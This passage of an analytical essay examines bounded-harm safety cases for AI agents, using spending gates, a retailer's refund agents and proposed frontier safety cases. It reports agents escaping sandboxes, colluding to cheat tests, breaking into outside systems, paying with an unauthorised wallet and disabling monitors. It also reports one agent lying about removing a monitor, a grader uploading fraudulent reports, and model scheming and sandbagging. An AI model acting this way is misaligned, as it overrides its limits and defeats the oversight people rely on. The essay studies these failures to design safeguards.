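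IEC 61508 therefore specifies development methods for software instead of a measured failure rate. Higher levels call for more rigorous methods, such as tests that exercise every branch of the code and, at the highest level, formal proof. The industrial technology company ABB lists this "systematic capability" as one of three conditions for achieving a level, together with the numerical failure target and limits on how the hardware is arranged. A gate with an excellent test record would not qualify for SIL 3 if its developers had not documented how they specified, reviewed and checked it.

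The evidence that such methods work comes mainly from industries that have used them for decades. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's companion paper, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. The accidents came from mistakes in the requirements or in the analysis behind them. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not properly addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor. For an agent's gate, this suggests that the code enforcing a $500 limit is less likely to be wrong than the assumption that the agent has no other way to spend money.

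### Trained models and the standards in 2026

These development methods transfer poorly to trained models. An engineer can trace each line of a conventional program to a requirement, but not each of the billions of numbers in a neural network. Testing every branch also loses its value, because a neural network performs nearly the same calculations on every input. A single test may run almost all of its code while revealing very little about its behaviour.

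Lefebvre Renard and colleagues add that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 percent accuracy, which falls far short of the hourly targets. If an agent attempted one forbidden action an hour, a gate that allowed 1 in 100 of them would fail 1,000 times as often as SIL 1 permits. The railway industry therefore uses AI only where safety does not depend on it.

Safety standards do not yet fully cover AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report published in 2024, gives guidance on using AI in safety-related systems. It acknowledges that measures such as code coverage do not work for AI, and recommends protective architecture and monitoring during operation. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still under development when Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote in September 2026. They conclude that the existing documents do not give clear rules for safety-critical railway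 uses.

They propose to work on explanations of a model's output, a precise description of the conditions in which it may operate, and robustness. To illustrate the second, they cite a system that inspects photographs of welds. Experts specified the acceptable brightness and allowed the image to be rotated by at most 30 degrees and the part to be shifted by at most 5 millimetres. An agent's operator could similarly restrict a refund model to requests that contain a valid order number and concern less than $500. A program can check both conditions, but checking whether the customer's message resembles the messages on which the developer tested the model is much harder.

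Some robustness methods can certify that a model's output stays the same for any input change smaller than a stated size. If the certified size is too small, the system can pass the case to a person or a slower method. This helps against slight changes to a camera image, but it offers less protection to an agent that reads email, because an attacker can insert a whole paragraph of instructions. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that such methods have worked only for relatively simple systems, and that a robust model can still be wrong.

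None of these proposals would currently let an operator assign a high safety integrity level to a language model that acts as a gate. They are more useful for improving a model whose errors another component will catch.

### Layers that fail together

Operators often add several safeguards and multiply their failure probabilities, which is correct if the safeguards fail independently. Two independent gates that each miss 1 in 10,000 forbidden actions would together miss 1 in 100 million. But if 1 percent of each gate's failures have a cause that defeats both, together they miss about 1 in a million, which is 100 times as many.

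How much independence matters depends on what the layers do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers for an agent that controls a robot in a care home. The first checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's policies before the robot starts. The second checks whether the robot may act in its current surroundings, for example whether a room is closed for a medical procedure. The third controls the robot's movements so that it does not hit anyone. Each layer guarantees something that the next one relies on, and each uses information that becomes available at a different time.

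In the paper's illustration, the three layers work with probabilities of 95, 90 and 92 percent, and all of them have to work because each prevents a different kind of harm. The chance that at least one fails is at most 5 + 10 + 8 = 23 percent, so the robot is safe with a probability of at least 77 percent, however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the probability is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or 78.7 percent, so assuming independence raises the claim by less than two percentage points.

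Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that adds the chances of two layers failing together. It gives an upper limit, so a safety case should not use it to claim a minimum level of safety. They mistakenly present its result, 83.0 percent, as a lower limit, even though their exact formula gives 82.6 percent for the same inputs.

Suppose instead that three gates guard against the same harm, with the same failure probabilities of 5, 10 and 8 percent. The harm occurs only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. But if the other two gates always fail when the best one does, the chance is 5 percent, or 1 in 20. Assuming independence could therefore understate the chance of harm by a factor of 125.

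There are good reasons to expect language models to fail together. Bensalem and colleagues note that several layers may use the same model, and that even different frontier models share much of their training data and receive the same plan to check. Bloomfield and Rushby add that some situations are hard to interpret, so separately developed systems may all get them wrong. The question is also hard to settle by testing, because a tester would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure to confirm directly that two gates together miss only 1 in 100 million forbidden actions.

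Using different kinds of safeguards helps more than using several similar ones. A spending ledger and a language model that screens payments can both fail, but a message that deceives the model doesn't affect the ledger's arithmetic. The two safeguards may still share a server, an administrator or a payment record, and a problem with any of these could defeat both.

Nuclear plants get some benefit from extra layers without having to prove that the layers are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that steps in when conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system that stops the reactor. The safety claim relies only on the shutdown system. The other two reduce the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive. An operator of agents could likewise have a language model screen every payment and refuse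 most of the bad ones, but base the safety case only on the reliability of the ledger behind it.

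## The bounded-harm argument, premise by premise

A reliable ledger supports only part of the claim that an agent's harm will stay below a limit. The whole argument has six premises:

1. The operator has listed every serious way in which the agent can do harm.
2. Each of these passes through a gate that the agent cannot alter or avoid.
3. The gate prices each action at no less than the loss it really causes.
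4. The gate adds up the losses over all agents, all their copies and the whole period.
5. People can detect trouble and stop the agent before its budget renews.
6. The total loss is acceptable to the people who would bear it.

The conclusion is that the agent is acceptably safe even if it behaves as badly as it can.

The first five premises produce a number. If every harmful action passes through the gate and costs no more than its price, the losses in one budget period cannot exceed the budget B. If people stop the agent within n periods, then

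total loss ≤ n × B.

This calculation doesn't depend on the agent's skill or intentions, but the bound requires all five premises to be true. An operator who is 95 percent sure of each premise can be only 75 percent sure of the bound, unless it can show that two or more premises could fail together.

### A retailer's refund agents

Suppose a retailer uses twelve copies of an agent that answers customers and issues refunds. A gate refuses any refund above $200 and stops all refunds once the twelve copies have together paid out $10,000 in a day. The retailer expects its accountants, who compare refunds with returned goods, to detect trouble and stop the agents within three days. If they do, the retailer can lose at most 3 × $10,000 = $30,000.

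| Premise | The retailer's support for it |
|---|---|
| 1. Complete list | The agents can spend money only by issuing refunds |
| 2. Unavoidable gate | Only the gate holds the payment credentials |
| 3. Sufficient price | A $200 refund uses $200 of the budget |
| 4. Full sum | All twelve copies draw on one ledger |
| 5. Timely stop | The accountants notice trouble within three days |
| 6. Acceptable total | The retailer would lose its own money and can afford $30,000 |

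The $200 limit means that a loss of $30,000 takes at least 150 refunds, which gives the accountants more chances to notice, though it doesn't change the total. If the daily limit resets at midnight, 72 hours of trouble that start late on Monday evening fall on four calendar days, and the agents could pay out $40,000. A ledger that always counts the previous 24 hours avoids this.

Engineers already build gates of this kind. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a rule that allows one refund per order, up to the purchase price. Brooker points out that the operator can then calculate exactly how much refunds can cost, whatever instructions a malicious message gives the agent. But that rule alone would let an agent refund every order the retailer has ever taken. Brooker's sample policy, which allows any refund below $500, doesn't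 limit the number of refunds either, so the retailer also needs the limit on the daily total.

If the gate fails, only the balance of the account behind it limits the loss, so agents with access to a $2 million account could lose all of it. The retailer could instead pay refunds from a separate account with no overdraft, funded in advance with $50,000. Suppose the gate fails once in ten years and each failure empties the account. Losses beyond the $30,000 that the retailer has already accepted would average $197,000 a year with the large account and $2,000 a year with the small one. Prefunding therefore makes the argument much less dependent on the gate. But the retailer loses this protection if it refills the account automatically, because one $50,000 refill before anybody notices the failure would double the possible loss.

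The case so far ignores customer data. To handle refunds, the agents read orders that contain names, addresses and phone numbers. An agent that puts one customer's address into a reply to another spends none of its budget, so the $30,000 limit doesn't cover the leak. The retailer can repair the first premise by adding leaks to its list of harms. But the third premise then fails, because the retailer has to put a price on each leaked record and can't know that the price is high enough.

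### Premise 1: the list of harms is complete

Leaked data was an easy omission to spot, but some researchers think nobody can complete the list of possible harms for the most capable models. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, contrast AI with construction. A bridge collapse may kill people, but not a billion, and the bridge's builders can estimate the worst outcome reasonably well. Developers of frontier AI discuss outcomes as bad as human extinction and disagree about when to expect them, so they do not know the bounds they are working within. They can collect worrying scenarios from experts and watch for warning signs, but the collection will leave out whatever the experts failed to imagine.

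Gaps matter more when a system is optimised to exploit them. Collman and colleagues warn that covering 99 percent of the possible routes may then stop only 1 percent of attacks. They also found that a developer had left out a known danger. Anthropic recognised in its March 2025 safety framework that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but made no commitments on persuasion because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a developer may leave out a danger after showing that its risk is below a stated figure, but not because it doesn't understand the danger.

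OpenAI's experience supports them. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, writes that some failures inevitably appear only when people start using a model, even after extensive testing. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after limited use revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

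A bounded-harm case needs a list of the agent's possible effects, not of the reasons it might cause them. A refund agent may pay the wrong amount because it misread the policy, because a customer tricked it, or for a reason nobody has thought of. The gate limits the payment in every case. The retailer only has to know what the agent can send, which is refund requests, database queries and messages to customers. It can read that list from the software's configuration, and a more inventive model doesn't make the list longer.

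This reply works for refunds, which end in a payment system with known rules, but not for messages, because the people who receive them may do almost anything in response. The retailer could fix most of this problem by letting the agents choose only from 40 approved messages, though the service would be somewhat worse. That option isn't available to a company whose model talks freely with millions of people or writes software for them, which is the kind of model Collman and colleagues have in mind.

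A gate that can only refuse actions also cannot limit harm from inaction. If the agents wrongly rejected every refund request, they would use none of their budget while customers went without money the retailer owed them. Most of this harm is delay if somebody later finds those customers and the retailer pays them.

### Premise 2: the agent cannot alter or avoid the gate

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through cybersecurity tests got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Many of the agents were also not supposed to communicate with one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises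 findings by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), used an unsanctioned channel to help one another cheat in the tests. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

A safety case that relied on this isolation would have failed at the second premise, and its budgets and prices would have been irrelevant because they apply only to actions that reach the gate.

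The company has since disclosed more incidents, bringing its list to 19 by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one June incident, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. If the testers had capped their own wallet at $100, the cap would have held but would not have limited this payment. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two more cases, in which agents doing routine coding work in October weakened the company's safety monitoring after interpreting ordinary instructions as permission to do so.

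These incidents do not show how often gates fail, because nobody has published the number of runs in which the controls held, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the July tests, and the outside investigators did not assess their effectiveness. The tests also asked the agents to find and exploit security flaws, which is unusual work. But the premise is that the agent *cannot* avoid the gate, so a single counterexample refutes it for a given design.

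An operator can respond by limiting the agent's tools and access. In Brooker's design, the agent's only network connection is to the gate, and each tool must be built so that it can't be used for purposes its designers did not intend. A refund agent that can't run code, open web pages or see passwords has few ways around the gate. A coding agent has many more, and the operator can't remove them all without making the agent useless.

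Making the model harder to deceive is not a substitute. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes language models as "inherently confusable", meaning that an attacker may always be able to get one to misuse its authority. Designers should therefore reduce both the chance and the impact of such attacks. The NCSC suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

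The prefunded account puts a second limit on the refund agents, which the bank enforces even if the retailer's gate fails. That limit covers only the prefunded account. As the wallet incident shows, the retailer also has to check that the agents cannot reach anybody else's money.

### Premise 3: each price is at least the real loss

This premise is nearly trivial for refunds, because a $200 refund costs about $200. For most other actions, the operator has to estimate the cost. Insurers have held reserves against rare and costly events for more than a century, as Chen notes, but they usually have long records of claims, and an operator with a new agent has none.

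*CASEL* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding which of an agent's steps can run without further checks, states two conditions that the prices have to satisfy. First, whenever the agent runs a step directly, the step's expected harm, given everything known at that moment, is no more than its price. Second, the prices of these steps never add up to more than B. The total expected harm of these steps is then at most B, because it is the sum of their expected harms, each of which is at most the step's price.

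A calibrated estimate, meaning one that is right on average, does not satisfy this condition. Suppose a gate estimates the expected harm of every step at $10, but half of the available steps have an expected harm of $2 and the other half $18. The estimate is right on average, but an agent that took only the riskier steps could take 100 of them on a budget of $1,000 and cause an expected $1,800 of harm. It could do this without intending to, because riskier steps may get more work done. The result in *CASEL* also limits only the average harm, and it leaves out any harm from steps that the system diverted for checking.

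Prices can also be too low because the operator multiplies averages. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt a formula that banks use for loans. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm spreads to get an agent's expected harm, but warn that these factors tend to rise together. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 actions goes wrong on quiet days, at a cost of $100, while 9 in 1,000 go wrong on days with an attack, at a cost of $900 each. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the averages are 5 in 1,000 and $500, which gives a price of $2.50 per action. The true expected loss is $4.10 per action, because failures are both more frequent and more expensive on attack days.

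Better statistics would fix that error, but the retailer would still have no price for a leaked address. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, argue that there is no defensible rate for converting an exposed customer record into dollars, and that choosing one anyway "hides a value judgement inside a constant". They add that a reserve of money protects against a loss only if somebody can make the loss good later, as a retailer can with a mistaken refund.

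The obvious remedy is to limit records separately from money. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separate budgets for losses that have no common unit, though their experiments did not include any. The retailer's gate could let an agent open only the order of the customer it is talking to, and let the twelve copies together open at most 500 orders a day, so they could expose at most 1,500 in three days. This limits the number of records exposed but doesn't bound the harm, because most customers would hardly notice that a stranger had seen their address, while a customer hiding from a violent former partner might be in danger.

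If the retailer insisted on one budget in dollars, it would have to set a single price for looking up any order. At $5 per order, the agents could look up 2,000 orders a day within the $10,000 budget, but that price would be far too low for the customer in hiding. A price of $1 million would be high enough for nearly everyone, but the agents couldn't open any orders because even one would exceed the budget.

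### Premise 4: the sum covers every agent, every copy and the whole period

If each of the twelve copies had its own daily limit of $10,000, together they could lose $120,000 a day. A shared ledger instead limits their combined losses to $30,000. This limit does not depend on how the copies' failures are related, so it holds even if all twelve make the same mistake at the same moment.

This is an advantage over an argument from averages. When agents fail independently, the losses of a large fleet are fairly predictable, because some agents do well while others do badly. Nagaraj and Lee show that when the agents share a model, the fleet's expected shortfall, relative to its size, has a floor that adding more agents cannot lower. Mixing different models helps only partly, because agents that follow one another more closely under stress can fail together even without a shared model. Nagaraj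 and Lee chose their parameters for illustration and did not calibrate them to real fleets, so their results establish that the floor exists but not how high it is.

A harder problem is that there may be no one responsible for limiting the combined loss across deployments. Suppose a supplier sells the same refund agent to 1,000 retailers, and each retailer has a sound argument that it cannot lose more than $30,000. One faulty update could cost them a combined $30 million in three days. Every retailer's safety case would still be correct, but none would include the combined loss. The supplier is in the best position to limit that loss. If it first sent each update to ten retailers and waited three days, a fault that became apparent in that time would cost at most $300,000.

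Another limit of addition is that agents' abilities don't add up the way money does. OpenAI found that the agents in the July incident may have achieved much more by pooling their work than any one of them could have alone. If so, a reviewer who assessed each of the 1,200 agents separately and added up the results would have underestimated the group. This matters little for refunds, because twelve cooperating agents face the same ledger as one, but it matters a great deal when the possible harm depends on what the agents can find out or break into.

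### Premise 5: people stop the agent before its budget renews

The retailer's three-day figure is the weakest number in its case. A customer who receives an undeserved refund has little reason to report it, so the retailer has to find the error itself.

Human fraud often goes unnoticed for much longer. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) studied 2,402 cases from 143 countries for *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). A typical case went undetected for 12 months, and the median loss was $104,000, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). The ACFE also reports that organisations with anti-fraud controls tend to detect fraud sooner and lose less, although they may differ from other organisations in other ways.

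The comparison with employees is imperfect, since a fraudster usually tries to stay hidden and a confused agent may not. But recent incidents with agents also took a long time to discover. OpenAI added four June cases to its list in October, and it had discovered three of them only in August or September. The payment from the cryptocurrency wallet was made on 26 June and discovered in September, at least 67 days later. At $10,000 a day, that delay would have raised the retailer's possible loss from $30,000 to $670,000.

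The July incident shows that people can notice odd activity without detecting the problem behind it. OpenAI's agents left their first unsanctioned message for one another on 12 May, and one of the company's teams noticed such activity in late May. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

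Automatic monitoring shortens the delay but does not ensure that harmful actions are stopped in time. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The service does not hold each action until its review is complete, and it can miss problems, so OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. An agent may also interfere with the monitor or mislead the people who rely on it. ABC News reports that in one of the October cases, the agent removed a monitor and then told the user that it had not.

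Small losses can also take longer to detect than large ones. If the agents paid out $10,000 in undeserved refunds every day, the accountants would probably notice within three days. But $300 a day, mixed in with thousands of dollars of ordinary refunds, might go unnoticed for a year and add up to $109,500, more than three times the supposed maximum. The three-day detection time therefore has to hold for the pattern of losses that is hardest to notice.

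This premise would be better supported if the gate did not renew the budget until an accountant had signed off the refunds already made. If the accountant were late, the retailer's service would suffer and customers would be annoyed, but the loss from refunds would not keep growing. This helps only if the accountant checks the refunds before signing.

The retailer could also have an employee check a random tenth of all refunds against the warehouse's records. Each bad refund then has a 90 percent chance of escaping the check, so the chance that 29 in a row escape is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 percent. The employee therefore has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the first 29, which together cost at most $5,800. This holds whether the agents issue them over a day or a year. The retailer has to add whatever the agents pay out between a refund and its check, and the agents must not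 be able to influence which refunds the employee selects. Under those conditions, the retailer can defend its loss estimate without guessing how quickly it would detect bad refunds.

### Premise 6: the total is acceptable to those who bear it

The retailer may accept a loss of $30,000 of its own money, as long as no cheap precaution would lower it further, but it cannot accept losses on behalf of other people. Neither Hugging Face nor the owner of the cryptocurrency wallet had a say in whether OpenAI's tests were worth the risk, so a safety case for those tests could have satisfied everyone at OpenAI and still failed at this premise.

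The retailer also decides which kinds of harm to count, as the deploying company does in Nagaraj and Lee's framework. Its $30,000 figure leaves out harm involving its customers' addresses.

One remedy is for the retailer to tell customers what the agents can see and let them deal with an employee instead. This protects a customer's data only if the gate then refuses the agents access to that customer's orders, because otherwise the agents could leak them while serving somebody else. The retailer can't offer the same choice to strangers who would suffer if an agent escaped its limits, because nobody knows in advance who they are.

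Whether people accept the risk also depends on which figure they see. If the retailer's board approves a loss of $30,000, it has not approved the $2 million that the agents could lose if the gate failed. The safety case should therefore state both figures and the chance that the gate fails.

Stating any figure would improve on common practice. Collman and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025, and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company considered acceptable or described a process for estimating it. Collman and colleagues contrast this with NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. They want developers to publish numbers, even guesses, so that other people can dispute them.

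### Which agents the argument fits

The argument fits agents with a few narrow tools whose mistakes cost money or damage data that somebody can restore. Besides refund agents, these include purchasing agents that pay from a small balance and agents that edit staged copies of files. In each case, the operator can list the tools, the harm from an action has an obvious limit, and a gate can enforce the budget without interpreting content.

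For many agents, the bounded-harm argument covers only some of the harms they could cause. The retailer can claim that its agents will lose no more than $30,000 in refunds and argue separately that a serious leak of customer data is unlikely. The second argument needs different evidence, such as tests of what the agents reveal under attack. It is better to keep the two claims separate than to add a made-up dollar value for leaked data to a well-supported limit on refunds, because the total would be no more reliable than the made-up value.

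**Persuasion.** A gate can count the messages an agent sends to change people's minds, but it cannot determine how much harm each one could do. The same message may have no effect on a million readers and lead one other reader to give up a medical treatment. The operator cannot list the possible consequences either, so the argument fails at the first premise as well as the third. Limiting the number of messages or recipients still reduces the harm, but nobody can say what the remaining harm might be.

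**Disclosure.** The argument fails at the pricing premise for any agent that handles secrets and can send text to outsiders. Removing either the secrets or the ability to send text restores a bound, but then the agent no longer does its intended work.

**Cyber capability.** An agent whose job is to find and exploit security flaws needs the same skills that would let it get past its gate. The operator cannot remove those skills without defeating the agent's purpose, so the second premise is weakest where the agent is most useful. Ordinary agents also gain these skills as general-purpose models improve. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that its models can find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless safeguards are sufficient, and it expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. A gate that stopped last year's model may not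 stop its successor. Even if a refund agent's task stays the same, withholding code execution and network access from it therefore becomes more important with each new model.

**AI research.** An agent that writes training data or code for another model can do harm long after its budget period has ended or it has been stopped, through copies of that model that other people run. Limiting the agent's computing time limits how much work it does but not what follows from that work, so the argument fails at the summing premise. Such an agent may also work on the tests and monitors that other safety cases depend on. On 6 October, according to Forlini, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. A false test result uses none of an agent's budget, and the loss comes later, when somebody relies on the result to release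 another model.

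## How frontier AI safety case proposals compare

The agents that fit the bounded-harm argument worst, such as those that find security flaws or train other models, rely on the abilities that worry frontier developers most. Most of the safety cases that researchers have proposed for frontier models since 2024 make a different top claim, that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe regardless of who uses it or why. They leave smaller losses aside.

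### Four reasons to expect no catastrophe

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer could make into four types:

- **Inability.** The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if nobody restricted it.
- **Control.** The model could not cause a catastrophe given the restrictions around it, which is the type that bounded-harm cases belong to.
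- **Trustworthiness.** The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- **Deference.** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe.

They define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They expect developers to move down the list as models become more capable.

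A trustworthiness argument claims that an agent will behave correctly, which is hard to establish by testing because tests can miss rare failures. Suppose one request in 10 million makes a model misbehave badly. A developer who ran a million random tests would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing this happen. If users then sent a billion requests a day, it would happen about 100 times a day. Users may also collectively put more effort into finding such requests than the testers did. Clymer and colleagues add that a model might behave well only while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave, and that ruling this out will probably take fundamental research advances.

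Deferring to advisers still requires someone to show first that the advisers are trustworthy. In October 2026, an OpenAI grader with a job much like an adviser's tried to upload fraudulent reports.

### Inability as a harm bound

An inability argument is a harm bound, since the model's lack of capability limits the harm it can do, whatever it attempts. It has one advantage over a gate, which restricts what the model is allowed to do and protects only the deployment it belongs to. If a model cannot design a dangerous pathogen, that remains true after someone steals a copy of it or jailbreaks it.

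The inability bound is also very loose. A model that could not kill a thousand people might still empty a retailer's $2 million account. The retailer's $30,000 limit on refunds, in turn, has no effect on what the same model does for anyone else. The developer and the retailer would need separate safety cases because they limit different losses.

Clymer and colleagues describe the steps of an inability argument. A red team, which plays the part of an attacker, lists the ways in which the model or its users could cause a catastrophe. It then designs "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plans. The argument requires that the model still fails these tasks after the developer has trained it specifically to do them. The training is needed because a model may otherwise perform below its ability on a test.

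The developer then also has to defend the claims that the training would have brought out the ability if the model had it, that the model will not gain the ability while in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues consider the last claim hard to justify because attackers can connect a model to other software that makes it more capable, and a red team is unlikely to find the best combination.

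The proxy tasks must also be much easier than the real plans. Suppose a model fails 100 attempts to break into a simulated company network. Its true success rate could still be 3 percent, by the calculation used earlier for gates. If the simulation were as hard as a real network, criminals who made 1,000 attempts a day could expect up to 30 successes a day.

Inability arguments weaken with each generation of models. An account that holds $500 limits the loss to that amount whichever model has access to it, but a new model can usually do more harm than the last, and the developer learns how much more only from new tests. These tests can also stop being informative. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, the best task-based tests in Anthropic's assessment of whether its models could automate AI research have "saturated". Models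 now do so well on them that the results can no longer establish an inability.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 test runs in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the company's model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of them, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the runs don't show how the model behaves in ordinary use. But an inability argument is supposed to hold without safeguards, so a developer could no longer claim that Mythos 5 is unable to cause harm outside a test. The developer would have to argue that the harm falls short of a catastrophe, which is harder to test.

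### From the model to the whole system

Buhl and colleagues require a safety case to state objectives as well as provide arguments, evidence and a scope. An objective must concern an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. Showing that the design follows a standard or that the developer used the best available tests is not sufficient.

This condition distinguishes a safety case from the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish. A framework is a company's policy for all its models, and it usually names dangerous capabilities and the thresholds at which the company will add safeguards. By proving that a model is below every threshold, a developer shows that it followed its own policy. Buhl and colleagues would also require the developer to explain why a model below those thresholds poses an acceptable risk.

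Safety engineers at the University of York object that cases for frontier models consider capabilities in isolation from any particular use. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a case for the whole system instead. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The case weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, connects the technical evidence to its social setting, and builds on established safety practice. It has four parts, which could apply to the refund agents as follows:

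| Part of the case | What the retailer would have to argue |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Customers get fair treatment, and those affected accept the trade-offs |
| Whole system | The gate, the ledger and the accountants together control the hazards |
| Model for a specific purpose | Any model trained to spot fraudulent claims works for this shop's customers |
| General-purpose model | The underlying language model has known capabilities and working safeguards |

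The bounded-harm argument belongs in the second row. The first row would cover wrongly refused refunds, which the spending limit misses because they use none of the agents' budget. Habli and colleagues want the parts to inform one another. In their example of a system that recommends sepsis treatments, doctors identify a dangerous recommendation, such as a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high, and developers penalise the model for it in training. The BIG argument is better than a bounded-harm case at finding neglected harms, but it offers no method for calculating a maximum loss.

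All these proposals draw on other industries' use of safety cases, but the evidence that safety cases work in those industries is limited. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopted them because the idea seemed convincing, without conclusive evidence that it works. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, which is some support, although they have an interest in thinking so.

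### The danger of paper safety

Feakins and colleagues argue that work on frontier AI uses the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice. Their main complaint is that the typical proposal starts only when a developer has finished a model and wants to release it. The developer tests the model, finds nothing too dangerous and presents this result as the safety argument. Aircraft engineers also run tests before release, but the safety case for an aircraft rests on decisions they made throughout its design. An AI developer could similarly remove material about weapons from the training data, or consider the risks of a model whose reasoning people cannot read before deciding to build it.

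They also find the hazard analysis inconsistent. If a safety case covers only catastrophes, it is unclear whether a model pursuing a slightly wrong goal is a hazard from the start, or only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. Such a case may also ignore psychological harm from a model that flatters its users. Leaving out smaller harms is a large omission for agents, because the case would not cover the deletion of Lemkin's database.

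Feakins and colleagues point out that in one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. None of the work they list on frontier safety cases had gone through formal peer review.

Feakins and colleagues give an example safety case whose top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards, a model that conceals its real aims and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and it asks for evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards. The example clearly improves the process, but it does less to settle how much risk may remain. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that reduced scheming in tests from over 10 percent to under 1 percent, and suggest that the developer might accept the remaining scheming. If 1 percent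 were the rate per task, an agent that performed 1,000 tasks a day would scheme ten times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agent can access.

They also suggest that developers' capability levels resemble safety integrity levels. The resemblance is slight, because a capability level describes how dangerous a model is, not how reliable its safeguards are. A closer equivalent would require, for example, that a filter miss no more than 1 in 1,000 requests for help with a weapon.

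Critics use "paper safety" for a safety case that only confirms what its authors already believed. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, discussed it again in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017). The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case and received a large amount of paper describing the aircraft as safe "when manifestly it was not". The authors had assumed from the beginning that the aircraft was safe and missed obvious risks. The review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

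According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. Clymer and colleagues want reviewers to read a risk case alongside the safety case, in effect putting the AI system on trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. That is historically true, but it is not an argument against using both.

### Greenblatt's objection

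Ryan Greenblatt makes a related objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). He argues that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects on researchers", because they would have to argue that a model is safe when they should be finding out whether it is. He expects the effect to be worse at an AI company, which would probably go ahead even without a good case and would want the document to make it look responsible.

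Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports that collect the evidence for and against a catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. The reports would not have to include a verdict. Outside experts without a financial interest would review each report and check what the company had removed from the public version.

Greenblatt also considers the best opposing argument, which is that developers should have to prove safety because evidence about AI risk will be sparse and companies can avoid looking for it. Under that rule, sparse evidence means that developers should stop, whereas they may continue if critics have to prove danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden belongs on developers, but he doubts that a poor safety case would cause enough outrage to stop a release. He suggests that a developer could include a safety case in its risk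 report so that others can criticise it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing paper safety. In their field, the people who write a safety case are supposed to gather evidence about risks throughout development, which is the work he wants done. They are right about good practice, but Greenblatt is predicting how companies will behave under commercial pressure. The Nimrod case supports his prediction, because it came from a defence industry with rules for safety cases and long experience with them.

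A bounded-harm case is somewhat less exposed to the problem, because a sceptical reviewer can try to make the agent exceed its $10,000 spending limit, and the result doesn't depend on what the authors hoped. But a company may still be tempted to choose its limits selectively, reporting the losses it can cap and omitting the ones it can't.

### What developers and the AISI publish

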